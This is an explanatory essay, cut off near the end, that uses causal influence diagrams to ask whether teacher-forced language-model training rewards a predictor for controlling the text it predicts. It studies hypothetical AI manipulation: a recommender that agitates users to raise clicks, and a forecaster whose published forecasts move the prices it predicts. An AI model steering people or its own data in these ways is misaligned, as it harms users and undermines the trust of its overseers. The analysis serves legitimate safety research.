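# Do teacher-forced predictors have an incentive to control what they predict? A causal analysis

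## Teacher forcing and how causal diagrams define an incentive to control

Teacher forcing is a way of training a program to predict sequences, such as text. At each position, the program receives the true earlier items and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. Its own guesses never enter the sequence. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes the method as the implicit standard for language models built on the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots.

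A common claim is that a teacher-forced predictor gains nothing in training by making later words easier to predict. For example, suppose a training text contains the sentence "They flew to Oslo in March." Many cities could follow "They flew to". "Hong" would be a convenient choice, because "Kong" almost always follows it and the next prediction would be very easy. But the next word in the text is "Oslo". A predictor that assigns high probability to "Hong" gets a bad score at this position, and it still has to predict what comes after "They flew to Oslo", because its prediction doesn't change the text.

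Not every system is in this position. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a content recommender that performs well by manipulating its users into more predictable preferences. Distinguishing the two situations by proof rather than intuition requires a definition of "incentive" precise enough that its absence can be derived from stated assumptions. Causal influence diagrams provide one.

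### Next-token prediction, log loss and free-running

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic task is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The usual grade is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. With natural logarithms a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.02 costs 3.91, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total over the text,

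$$L = -\sum_{t} \log q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $q$ is the model's probability. Under teacher forcing, every $x$ in this sum comes from the training text.

In the Oslo sentence, suppose an honest prediction gives 0.02 each to "Oslo" and "Hong". If a model raises "Hong" to 0.9 and shrinks everything else in proportion, "Oslo" gets about 0.002, and the model's loss on "Oslo" rises from 3.9 to 6.2. The context for the next prediction does not change, so the model does not make up for this with lower loss later.

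A standard identity shows what an incentive to control the text would have to work on. If the next token follows the distribution $p$ given its context, then the expected log loss of a prediction $q$ is

$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text is at that point. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero when they match. Ordinary learning lowers the divergence, whereas a predictor that steered the text towards easy continuations would lower the entropy.

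When a chatbot writes an answer, there is no finished text to supply the context, so the model samples a token from its own probabilities, appends it, and predicts again from the longer sequence. This is called free-running. In this mode, producing "Hong" would make the next token, "Kong", easy to predict.

Much of the criticism of teacher forcing starts from this gap between training and use. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes exposure bias, in which a model that has seen only correct earlier tokens must rely on its own, and one mistake leads to more. A survey, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), discusses teacher forcing as a case of misaligned supervision. Both criticisms concern output quality. A model could suffer badly from exposure bias even if its training never rewarded it for controlling anything.

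### Causal models with a decision in them

A structural causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from its direct causes, called its parents, and a random input of its own. The random inputs are independent of one another. No variable can cause itself, even indirectly, so the random inputs determine the value of every variable. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

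An intervention replaces the rule that determines one variable with a constant. Setting $X$ to $x$ can change variables downstream of $X$ but not those upstream. $Y_x$ is the value that another variable $Y$ would then take with the same random inputs.

A causal influence diagram adds a decision-maker to the graph. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, start from influence diagrams, a tool for modelling decisions that dates from the 1980s, and require every arrow to stand for causal influence. The nodes come in these kinds:

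- Decision nodes have no rule of their own. The decision-maker supplies it.
- Utility nodes hold real numbers, and the decision-maker's aim is to make their expected sum as large as possible.
- The rest are ordinary variables with rules, which the decision-maker may or may not be able to observe or influence.

An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the decision-maker can observe before deciding. A policy is a rule that turns these observations, and optionally private randomness, into a decision. Fixing a policy turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can compute the expected utility. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives higher expected utility.

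In an analysis of training, the decision-maker can be the procedure that selects a network's parameters. Whether the trained network itself optimizes anything is a separate question.

Everitt and colleagues also separate the graph from its parameterization. The graph specifies which variables may directly influence others, and the parameterization specifies the values each variable can take and exactly how the variables depend on one another. Many models share one graph, so a result derived from the graph alone holds without any measurement of the quantities involved.

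### The definition, worked through on a recommender

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, calls the formal concept an instrumental control incentive. In one of the paper's examples, a system chooses which posts to show a user and receives the number of clicks as its utility. The posts affect the clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The influenced opinions also depend on the user's original opinions, which no post can change.

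Some invented numbers make this concrete. The recommender chooses between a balanced feed and a heated one, and the user ends up either calm or agitated. Expected clicks per session are:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced feed | 4 | 9 |
| Heated feed | 3 | 8 |

In any given state of mind, a user clicks one time fewer on the heated feed than on the balanced feed. But the heated feed agitates more users, and agitated users click more. Of every ten users, one becomes agitated on either feed, five become agitated only on the heated feed, and four stay calm on both. These three groups represent users' original opinions, which the recommender cannot observe. The balanced feed averages $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.5$ clicks and the heated feed averages $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 3 = 6.0$, so the optimal policy is to show the heated feed.

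Does the recommender gain those clicks through the user's opinions? Deleting the opinions from the model would not answer this, since the clicks depend on them. The definition uses a nested counterfactual instead. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable in question, $U$ the total utility and $\mathrm{pa}_D$ the values that the decision-maker observes. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ in the context $\mathrm{pa}_D$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

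$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,].$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary expected utility of the optimal policy. To compute the left-hand side, we first work out $X_d$, the value $X$ would have taken had the decision been $d$. We then return to the original situation, with the optimal decision still in place, force $X$ to equal $X_d$, and let everything else run as usual.

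For the recommender, $X$ is the user's influenced opinions and $d$ is the balanced feed, so the user sees the heated feed but has the opinions that the balanced feed would have produced. One user in ten is agitated and clicks 8 times, while the other nine are calm and click 3 times each. The average is 3.5 clicks, compared with 6.0 under the optimal policy. These averages differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions.

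Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the same calculation by imagining that the decision-maker has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts through every other route. There is an incentive on $X$ if the copy that works through $X$ makes a difference to utility. That copy's effect on utility is known as the natural indirect effect in mediation analysis, the statistical study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

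The inequality should be read as requiring only some $d$, although *Agent Incentives* prints it with no quantifier on $d$. If it had to hold for every $d$, no variable could ever carry an incentive. There is always a deterministic optimal policy, and when $d$ is the decision that policy takes, $X_d$ equals $X$ and the two sides are equal. The paper's proof that the graphical test is complete also uses one particular $d$.

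Other papers in the same line of work confirm the weaker reading. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explicitly require that, for every optimal policy, there exist a context of positive probability and an alternative decision for which the two sides differ. They call the concept simply a "control incentive". Their wording lets the context vary from one optimal policy to the next, but this doesn't affect the graphical results. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) likewise has "there exists some $d$". Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), updates the theory but again leaves $d$ unquantified.

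### The path criterion and its proof

Computing nested counterfactuals requires the full model, which nobody has for a real recommender or corpus. *Agent Incentives* proves a criterion that requires only the graph. By Theorem 18, a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. A directed path follows the arrows forward. "Admits" means that at least one model with this graph has the incentive.

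The proof that there is no incentive without a directed path $D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$ is short. If there is no such path, then at least one of its halves, $D \to \dots \to X$ or $X \to \dots \to U$, is missing.

- If no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, the decision plays no part in computing $X$. For every setting of the random inputs, $X_d$ is the value that $X$ has anyway. Forcing a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so utility stays the same.
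- If no directed path leads from $X$ to any utility node, $X$ plays no part in computing utility. Forcing $X$ to any value at all, including $X_d$, leaves utility the same.

In both cases $U_{X_d} = U$ for every setting of the random inputs. The expectations are therefore equal for every policy, context and $d$, so the definition is not satisfied.

The argument doesn't depend on the policy being optimal, so it applies to bad policies as well as good ones. It also doesn't depend on the form of the rules or the probabilities of the random inputs, so if the path is missing, no parameterization of the graph can produce the incentive.

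If the path is present, we can conclude only that the graph permits an incentive, not that one exists. To prove that the test rules out an incentive only when the graph permits none, Carey builds a model in which the incentive exists. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are constant, so the utility at the end equals the decision. The optimal decision is 1, with utility 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under the decision 0, the variables after it would copy that 0 and utility would drop to 0. Another model with the same graph may have no incentive. For example, if calm and agitated users clicked equally often on each feed, the graph could still include an arrow from opinions to clicks, but the rule that determines clicks would not depend on opinions.

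So the criterion is best at showing that there is no incentive to control a variable, which is how the claim about teacher forcing uses it. But that conclusion depends entirely on the arrows left out of the diagram. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it asserts that one variable has no direct influence on another, while an arrow only allows for that influence. If the assertion is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too.

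### What the concept leaves out

An older concept, the value of control, is the utility a decision-maker would gain if it could set a variable, whether or not it can influence that variable. Everitt and colleagues studied this in 2019 under the name "intervention incentive". The graphical test is looser because it does not require a path from the decision to $X$. A directed path from $X$ to a utility node is enough, once information links that cannot help the decision are removed. Carey and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even with no way to do so.

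In the recommender example, the users' original opinions are such a variable. If the recommender could give every user the original opinions of the one in ten who gets agitated on any feed, it would show the balanced feed and collect 9 clicks instead of 6. The original opinions therefore have a value of control of 3, but there is no instrumental control incentive on them because no arrow leads to them from the posts. A predictor is in much the same position with a book that is already in print, since easier words would lower its loss but it has no way to put them in the book.

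Response incentives concern influence in the opposite direction, from the world to the decision. In *Agent Incentives*, there is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would change its decision after some intervention on that variable. If the recommender can observe its users' original opinions, it does best to show the heated feed only to the five in ten users whom that feed would agitate and the balanced feed to everyone else, for an average of 6.5 clicks. Every optimal policy then depends on the original opinions, so there is a response incentive on them, but still no incentive to control them.

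The same change shows why the definition of a control incentive includes a context. For the five in ten users who are susceptible, the heated feed earns 8 clicks, but it would earn 3 if their opinions were as the balanced feed leaves them. For the other five, the choice of feed does not change their opinions, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and there is no incentive in that context.

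Intention is harder to separate from the incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for it. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been at least as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The full definition adds conditions to exclude accidental outcomes. The heated feed's effect on opinions passes this test and is the reason for choosing that feed. If the balanced feed were guaranteed to leave users with the opinions that the heated feed gives them, it would average 7.0 clicks, more than the heated feed's 6.0.

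In a different version of the story, the heated feed is more enjoyable but tires people. Fresh users click 9 times on the heated feed and 5 times on the balanced one, while tired users click 6 times and 2 times. The heated feed tires six users in ten, and the balanced feed tires only one of those six. The heated feed is optimal, averaging 7.2 clicks against 4.7. It would average 8.7 if it caused only as much tiredness as the balanced feed. Because this differs from 7.2, tiredness carries an instrumental control incentive, even though it lowers the number of clicks. The recommender has no intention to tire anybody, because a balanced feed that tired as many users would average 3.2 clicks, which gives no reason to switch.

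The definition uses a "not equal" sign, so it covers effects that lower utility as well as effects that raise it. "Incentive" is therefore somewhat broader here than in ordinary speech. This does not weaken a proof that an incentive is absent, because ruling out the broad concept also rules out the narrow one.

Ward and colleagues show that the two concepts share a graphical criterion, the directed path from decision through variable to utility. But in their main definition of intention, the causal model represents what the agent believes, whereas the incentive in *Agent Incentives* depends on the situation as the modeller describes it. Under this definition of intention, a man who accidentally runs over a pedestrian on his way to murder his uncle does not intend the death, even if the pedestrian turns out to be the uncle. To rule out intention in a particular system, the arrow must therefore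 be missing from the model of that system's beliefs.

Side effects are the concept's largest omission. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. The causal diagram has a path from the fire to the car, but none from the car to Bob's utility, so he has no instrumental control incentive on the car even though he destroys it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their training method, which removes the incentive to control chosen variables. The resulting policy may still affect those variables systematically while pursuing something else. They add that removing the incentive leads to safe outcomes only if the variable is "stable", meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm, and that nobody yet knows how to prove stability.

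Some researchers prefer concepts that count side effects. Carey defines an impact incentive, which is present when every optimal policy moves a variable by more than some threshold from where a baseline policy would leave it. A graph permits this whenever the variable and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even on separate branches. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also uses a deliberately broader notion of influence incentive, and notes that it covers cases the control-incentive framework would class as accidental. There is a good case for using the broader notion for recommenders, because users whose politics have shifted will not much care whether the shift was instrumental. The narrower concept is the right one for the claim about teacher forcing, because that claim is about what training rewards, but readers should not take "no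 incentive" to mean "no influence".

### One decision at a time

Theorem 18 covers diagrams with a single decision. When there are several, whether an incentive exists at one decision can depend on what happens at the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. There is an incentive to control the second digit if the first digit entered is 9, but not if it is 8, because then the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

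Carey proves an extension that makes it easier to rule out control incentives. Suppose we treat every decision except one as an ordinary chance variable. If the resulting graph has no directed path from the remaining decision through $X$ to utility, then there is no control incentive on $X$ at that decision, whatever policies are used at the other decisions. We can repeat this check for each decision.

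*MONA* (2025) applies the original theorem in this way to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns actions from rewards. The method in its title, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gives the agent only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval for each action. At each action, the agent has a control incentive on that step's state and rewards but on nothing later, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one on every later state and reward.

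Analysing each decision separately can mislead, as Everitt and colleagues show with the actor-critic design. One component, the actor, chooses actions to obtain high scores from another, the critic, which learns to predict the reward. Looked at alone, the actor has no control incentive on the state of the environment, since its utility is the critic's score and the state does not lie on the path from action to score. Yet it behaves as if it had one, because the critic has learned which states lead to reward. Carey gives a similar case, crediting Paul Christiano, in which one reasonable diagram of a learning program shows the incentive and another does not, though the program behaves identically under both. Whether an incentive is absent always depends on the diagram, and the single-decision test is reliable only where no other part of the system adapts in a way that restores the missing path.

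Everitt and colleagues describe the alternative of treating the whole policy as one decision that fixes the rule for every individual choice. The theorem then applies, but we can no longer tell which choice an incentive belongs to. We can model a text predictor either way, because it makes a separate prediction at every position but uses one set of parameters for all of them.

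## The causal diagram of teacher-forced training

A text predictor makes a separate prediction at every position, so the most direct diagram of its training has one decision node per prediction. For a training text of $n$ tokens, each position $t$ contributes these nodes:

| Node | Kind | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| $X_t$, the true token | ordinary variable | from $X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}$ |
| $Q_t$, the predicted distribution for that token | decision | from $X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}$ (information links) |
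| $U_t = \log Q_t(X_t)$, the score | utility | from $Q_t$ and $X_t$ |

The arrows between tokens represent the writing of the text, since what an author writes next depends on what is already on the page. We could add a node for the author's plans, with arrows to every token, but it would be upstream of everything else and would not affect the argument. The information links represent teacher forcing, in which the model receives the true tokens up to $t-1$ before predicting position $t$. Each utility is minus the log loss at its position, so maximizing total utility is the same as minimizing total loss.

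In the sentence "They flew to Oslo in March", counting words as tokens, $X_4$ is "Oslo". The prediction $Q_4$ depends on "They flew to", and its only outgoing arrow leads to its score $U_4$. There is no arrow from $Q_4$ to "Oslo" or to "in", because the author chose those words before training began. There is also no arrow from $Q_4$ to $Q_5$, because the model receives "Oslo" as context for its next prediction even if it had bet on "Hong". (A transformer also passes internal activations forward from earlier positions. These can affect later predictions but not the text.)

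*Agent Incentives* requires every variable to have finitely many possible values and every utility to be a real number. Probabilities meet the first condition because a computer stores them at finite precision. Utilities meet the second as long as the model gives every token a probability above zero, which keeps the logarithm finite.

### No path from a prediction to the text

We analyze each prediction $Q_t$ separately, treating the others as ordinary variables that follow fixed rules. This is one of the ways Everitt and colleagues extend the single-decision analysis to several decisions. The only arrow out of $Q_t$ leads to its score $U_t$, and no arrow leaves a utility node, so $U_t$ is the only descendant of $Q_t$.

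Now take any token $X_s$, whether it comes before, at or after position $t$. It is not a descendant of $Q_t$, so no alternative prediction $d$ would change it. With $U$ as the sum of all the scores, the proof of the path criterion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_{(X_s)_d} \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}\,]$$

for every $d$ and every policy, so there is no instrumental control incentive on $X_s$. The same argument works for any group of tokens, such as the whole remainder of a document, because forcing several variables to the values they already have also changes nothing.

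This covers the token being predicted as well as later ones. Under these conditions, a prediction cannot make itself come true or make the next prediction easier. It can still affect its own score. Because a path that ends at a utility node counts as passing through it, $U_t$ has a control incentive, but this is only the incentive to predict well.

The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this property of the training goal "consequence-blindness" and attributes it to the same fact, that the training data already exist and so do not depend on the model's outputs. It distinguishes this property from caring only about the next token. Training can favour a model that prepares for later predictions without favouring one that tries to make the later text easier to predict.

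### The parameters as the single decision

The predictions in a real network share parameters, so changing the parameters to improve one prediction usually changes others. Checking the predictions one at a time, as if they were independent decisions, could therefore miss an incentive, as in the actor-critic example. We can avoid this by making the choice of parameters the only decision.

Let $\Theta$ be that decision. Each $Q_t$ is now an ordinary variable, computed from $\Theta$ and the true earlier tokens, and $U_t$ still depends on $Q_t$ and $X_t$. Treating $\Theta$ as the decision matches the definition in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), where teacher-forced training means finding the parameters that maximize the sum of next-token log-probabilities. The diagram also has only one decision, as the theorem requires. *Agent Incentives* describes this single-decision setting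 as adequate for supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers.

The descendants of $\Theta$ are the predictions and the scores. No token is a descendant of $\Theta$, so by Theorem 18 there can be no control incentive on any token. The predictions lie on paths of the form $\Theta \to Q_t \to U_t$, so there can be control incentives on them. This is appropriate, because the purpose of training is to shape the predictions. These paths also allow the best parameters to give up some accuracy at one position for more accuracy elsewhere, but the text being predicted stays the same.

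In practice, the training procedure uses the corpus to choose the parameters. We can represent this by adding information links from the tokens to $\Theta$. An arrow from $\Theta$ back to one of those tokens would then create a cycle, and causal influence diagrams must be acyclic, so the choice of parameters cannot affect the text it is based on.

The calculus of training leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that the distribution of the text did depend on the parameters, and call it $p_\theta$. The gradient of the expected loss, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest, would then have two terms:

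$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[L(x,\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[L(x,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)].$$

Gradient descent on the first term improves predictions of the existing text. Descent on the second term makes low-loss texts more common, which would be control over the data. If the text does not depend on the parameters, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ is zero and the second term vanishes.

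### A two-token example

Suppose every text has two tokens. The first is A or B, with probability 0.5 each. After A, the second token is always the same. After B, it is one of four tokens, each with probability 0.25. A predictor that could choose the first token would choose A, because the second token would then be certain.

We measure the loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms, so a token with predicted probability 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit and one with predicted probability 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits. The honest forecast has a loss of 1 bit on the first token. Its loss on the second token is 0 bits after A and 2 bits after B, which averages 1 bit. The expected total loss is 2 bits.

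Suppose instead that the predictor gives A a probability $a$ but still forecasts the second token honestly. Its expected loss is

$$C(a) = -\tfrac12\log_2 a - \tfrac12\log_2(1-a) + 1.$$

The final 1 is the loss on the second token. It does not depend on $a$ because half of the texts begin with B regardless of what the predictor outputs, and in those texts it has to predict what follows B.

| Forecast for A | First token | Second token | Total (bits) |
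|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| 0.99 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 4.33 |

Compared with forecasting A at 0.5, forecasting it at 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.85 bits in texts that begin with A and raises it by 2.32 bits in texts that begin with B. The two kinds of text are equally common, so the average loss rises. If 60% of the texts in a corpus began with A, the best forecast for that corpus would be 0.6. That forecast would fit the frequency of A in the data, regardless of how easy the second token is to predict after A.

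We can also apply the definition of a control incentive. Let the honest forecast be the optimal policy and let $d$ be the forecast of 0.9 for A. Both tokens are the same under either forecast, so forcing either token to the value it would have had under $d$ leaves the expected utility at −2 bits. Forcing the first score to the value it would have had under $d$ lowers the expected utility to −2.74 bits. There is therefore a control incentive on the first score but not on either token. This calculation would no longer hold if the second token depended on the token the model had written.

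In this example the second token is harder to predict after B because it is more random. A comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a similar model in which the second prediction can also be harder because it is harder to compute. One component predicts $z_1$ from an input $x$, and another predicts $z_2$ from $x$ and the true $z_1$. $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1$ is 0, but depends on $x$ in a complicated way when $z_1$ is 1. Training does not push the first component towards predicting 0 more often, because the second component receives the true $z_1$ whatever the first predicts.

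### Easier text would still be worth having

The predictor's score still depends on how hard the text is, and the tokens still have a positive value of control. Suppose the predictor could set the first token in the two-token example. It could choose A every time and forecast A with certainty, and the second token would then be certain too. The expected loss would fall from 2 bits to 0, so the value of control over the first token is 2 bits. Always choosing B would leave the expected loss at 2 bits, because the first token would add no loss but the second would add 2 bits every time.

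Controlling only the second token has a value of 1 bit, because the uncertainty about the first would remain. For a text of any length, the value of controlling every token is the entropy of the whole text, if the model can represent the true distribution. That entropy is the lowest expected loss any predictor can reach on the text as written, whereas a predictor that also wrote the text could bring the loss to zero by repeating one word.

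The graph has an arrow from each $X_t$ to $U_t$, which is enough to permit a positive value of control, but it has no arrow from the predictions to $X_t$.

An incentive to control something can also be absent because that thing does not affect the score. *Agent Incentives* proposes a redesigned recommender that is scored on the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of on actual clicks. Its posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect its score. A teacher-forced predictor lacks the incentive for a different reason, which is that it cannot make the text easier to predict, even though easier text would improve its score.

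This makes the result about teacher forcing sensitive to mistakes about what the predictor can affect. The redesigned recommender's score would not depend on opinions even if someone gave it a new way to influence them, but a predictor whose outputs gained influence over its training text would immediately benefit from making that text easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues point out that causal diagrams only approximate reality, so an agent may be able to influence a variable that is not downstream of any decision in the diagram. They cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes the game run arbitrary code, which a diagram drawn from the game's rules would not have shown.

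### The diagram for ordinary supervised learning

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler diagram of the same type for supervised learning. A system receives a question, such as an image, and gives an answer. Its reward depends on the answer and on the true label, which the paper treats as the state of the world. No arrow leads from the answer to the label, because the training labels come from an independent process. The paper places automated theorem proving in the same class, since a computer can check a proposed proof and the result does not depend on who reads it.

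Teacher-forced training consists of $n$ of these diagrams joined together. At each position, the question is the true text so far, the answer is the predicted distribution, and the label is the next token, which then becomes part of the next question. With a single question, the system could influence the data only through an arrow from the answer to the label. In a sequence, it could also do so through an arrow from the answer to the next question. Teacher forcing leaves out this second arrow by building the next question from the true label.

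Everitt, Kumar and colleagues also claim that a deployed supervised system keeps acting as if its answer has no effect on the label, whether or not it does. Its parameters no longer change after deployment and it receives no reward, so the authors describe its utility as "a kind of fiction" that is still useful for predicting its behaviour. This is a hypothesis about how trained systems generalize, and the missing arrow does not establish it, because the model could behave differently where the arrow is present. The missing arrow only establishes what the training procedure can gain.

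### Two missing arrows

People often explain the absence of an incentive by saying that the model trains on true tokens. That explanation runs together two facts about language-model training. Teacher forcing removes the arrow from a prediction to the context for later predictions. A fixed corpus removes the arrow from a prediction to the observations that determine the score. Either arrow can be missing while the other is present, as these cases show:

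| | Predictions cannot affect the observations | Predictions can affect the observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Context is the true history** | Training on finished text. No control incentive on context or observations. | An online forecaster that publishes its forecasts. Possible incentive on the observations, which later become context. |
| **Context includes the model's own outputs** | Training on finished text with the model's samples in place of true earlier tokens. Possible incentive on the context only. | A chatbot scored on how well it predicts the replies to its messages. Possible incentive on both. |

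The online forecaster shows that conditioning on the truth is not enough. Suppose that a system publishes a forecast of a company's share price every morning. Each evening it receives the actual price, which becomes part of the context for the next forecast, so its own guesses never replace the true history. This is teacher forcing exactly as defined. But traders read the forecasts and act on them. Everitt and colleagues describe how a trusted prediction that a company's stock will soon be worthless could help to bankrupt the company, and the system would then get full reward for its accuracy. The diagram contains the path

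$$Q_1 \to X_1 \to U_1,$$

and also the path

$$Q_1 \to X_1 \to X_2 \to U_2$$

if today's price affects tomorrow's. Theorem 18 therefore permits a control incentive on both prices.

In the opposite case, a model trains on a finished text but uses its own sampled tokens as context. If it samples "Hong" after "They flew to", "Hong" becomes part of the context, but the next word in the training text is still "in", so predicting "Kong" would score badly. The model's outputs can affect later scores by making the context more or less helpful for predicting the training text. The model can therefore have an incentive to influence the context, but not to influence the words of the training text.

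So the fixed corpus keeps the model's predictions from influencing the observations, and teacher forcing keeps them out of the context. The two are easy to confuse because training on finished text normally provides both. When a chatbot talks to a person, both arrows can appear at once, because its message becomes context for its later predictions and also influences the person's reply. Whether the chatbot has an incentive to steer the reply depends on whether it is scored on what follows.

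### What the diagram takes for granted

Even when the corpus is finished, a model's predictions can affect which tokens it trains on. For example, a training program might use the model's recent losses to choose the next documents. If $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the tokens the model actually trains on, the diagram then needs an arrow from earlier predictions to later tokens. To rule out this arrow, the choice of documents must be fixed as well as their text.

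*How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that consequence-blindness partly breaks down when the training data contain text written by other language models, because the data may then be correlated with the model's own behaviour. But correlation alone does not create a control incentive. If an earlier model wrote a document before the current training run began, the current model's predictions cannot change it, however similar the two models are, and the proof still applies. The missing arrow from predictions to data appears when the outputs of the model in training affect the data on which the same process later scores it.

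The diagram also leaves out any other way of choosing between models. Suppose a company trains ten models by teacher forcing, deploys all of them, and keeps the one with the lowest prediction error on what its users write next. A model that had made its users more predictable would have an advantage. Each training run would match the diagram, but the selection process as a whole would contain a path from a model's parameters, through its users' behaviour, to the company's choice of model.

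In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose rules that exclude these routes. Their predictor estimates the probability that statements are true, instead of predicting the next token, but it also trains on a fixed dataset. They consider only causal models in which deployed predictions do not cause the observations in that dataset. They also require consequence-invariant training, which means that the effects of deploying a predictor must not influence which predictor is selected. This rule covers the choice between saved versions of a model as well as the loss, so the company in the example would break it. Observations of a deployed predictor's effects may enter the dataset for a later training run, but not for the current one.

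They also give a formal test that uses relabellings of future events. A relabelling may swap one possible future for another, as long as it leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities the predictor had before it saw any data. A training objective is consequence-invariant if no such relabelling changes the predictor's score. The log loss on a finished text passes this test because it depends only on predictions about tokens that already exist, which no relabelling changes.

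Bengio and colleagues similarly require that, during training, relabelling the future does not change the probability of any update from one predictor to the next. The log loss does not guarantee this. A network uses the same parameters for questions about the past and the future, so learning from old text also changes its forecasts, in ways that depend on its architecture. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strong and difficult to test from a predictor's behaviour. It is therefore much easier to show that an objective does not reward influence than to show that the whole training process treats all possible futures evenly.

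Applying the diagram to a real language model requires these assumptions:

- Every prediction in training uses the true earlier tokens as context, whatever the model predicted for them.
- The model's predictions affect neither the content of the training texts nor the choice of which texts it trains on.
- The training procedure selects the parameters only by their log loss on those texts, with no further selection based on what happens after deployment.
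- The trained model behaves as the training diagram describes, even in settings where its outputs can influence what it will later observe.

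## Preparing for later tokens through internal states

A transformer's computation at one position also feeds its predictions at later positions, and training adjusts the earlier computation to make it more useful there. This is compatible with the claim that a teacher-forced predictor gains nothing by making later tokens easier to predict. A model could lower its later losses by preparing better for the existing text or by changing that text, but teacher forcing on a fixed corpus rewards only preparation.

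Discussions of whether language models are "myopic" often run several properties together. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates them:

- **Forethought** means reasoning about what comes later in order to predict the next token. For example, predicting a strong chess player's next move may require working out how the opponent would reply.
- **A trade-off across positions** means giving up some accuracy on one token to gain accuracy on later ones.
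- **Disregard of consequences**, the consequence-blindness described earlier, means that the effects of a prediction on later events play no part in which predictions training favours.

Ordinary training on a fixed text encourages a model to prepare for later tokens and can produce trade-offs in how it uses its computation. It does this without taking into account how the model's outputs affect the world.

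### How a later loss reaches an earlier computation

At each position, a transformer computes one vector per layer, called a hidden state. Attention makes these vectors available to later positions. The model computes a key and a value from each earlier hidden state. The keys determine how much weight each earlier position gets, and the model adds up the values using those weights. A prediction at position 20 can therefore depend on a vector from position 5.

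Training computes gradients by working backwards from each loss through every calculation that contributed to it. If the vector from position 5 contributed to the prediction at position 20, the loss at position 20 also produces a gradient for the computation at position 5.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the gradient accordingly. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on the prediction that the model makes after reading token $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be the parameters as used at that position. The parameters have the same values everywhere, but each use contributes its own gradient. For the total loss $L$,

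$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \Big[\, \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j \Big].$$

The first term in the brackets improves the immediate prediction. The inner sum improves the hidden states that later positions read.

Both are gradients of the loss on a text that stays the same, because attention carries information between hidden states without changing any token.

Storing information for later positions competes with predicting the next token. Monea and colleagues built a transformer that does these jobs in two separate steps per token. Later positions can read the prediction step only for a short time. This design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes tested, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, and the improvement grew from 0.042 to 0.068. Extra computation explains only part of the gain, since a control model that took the same number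 of steps but did both jobs in one of them had a loss about 0.02 higher than the new design.

### Hidden states in the diagram

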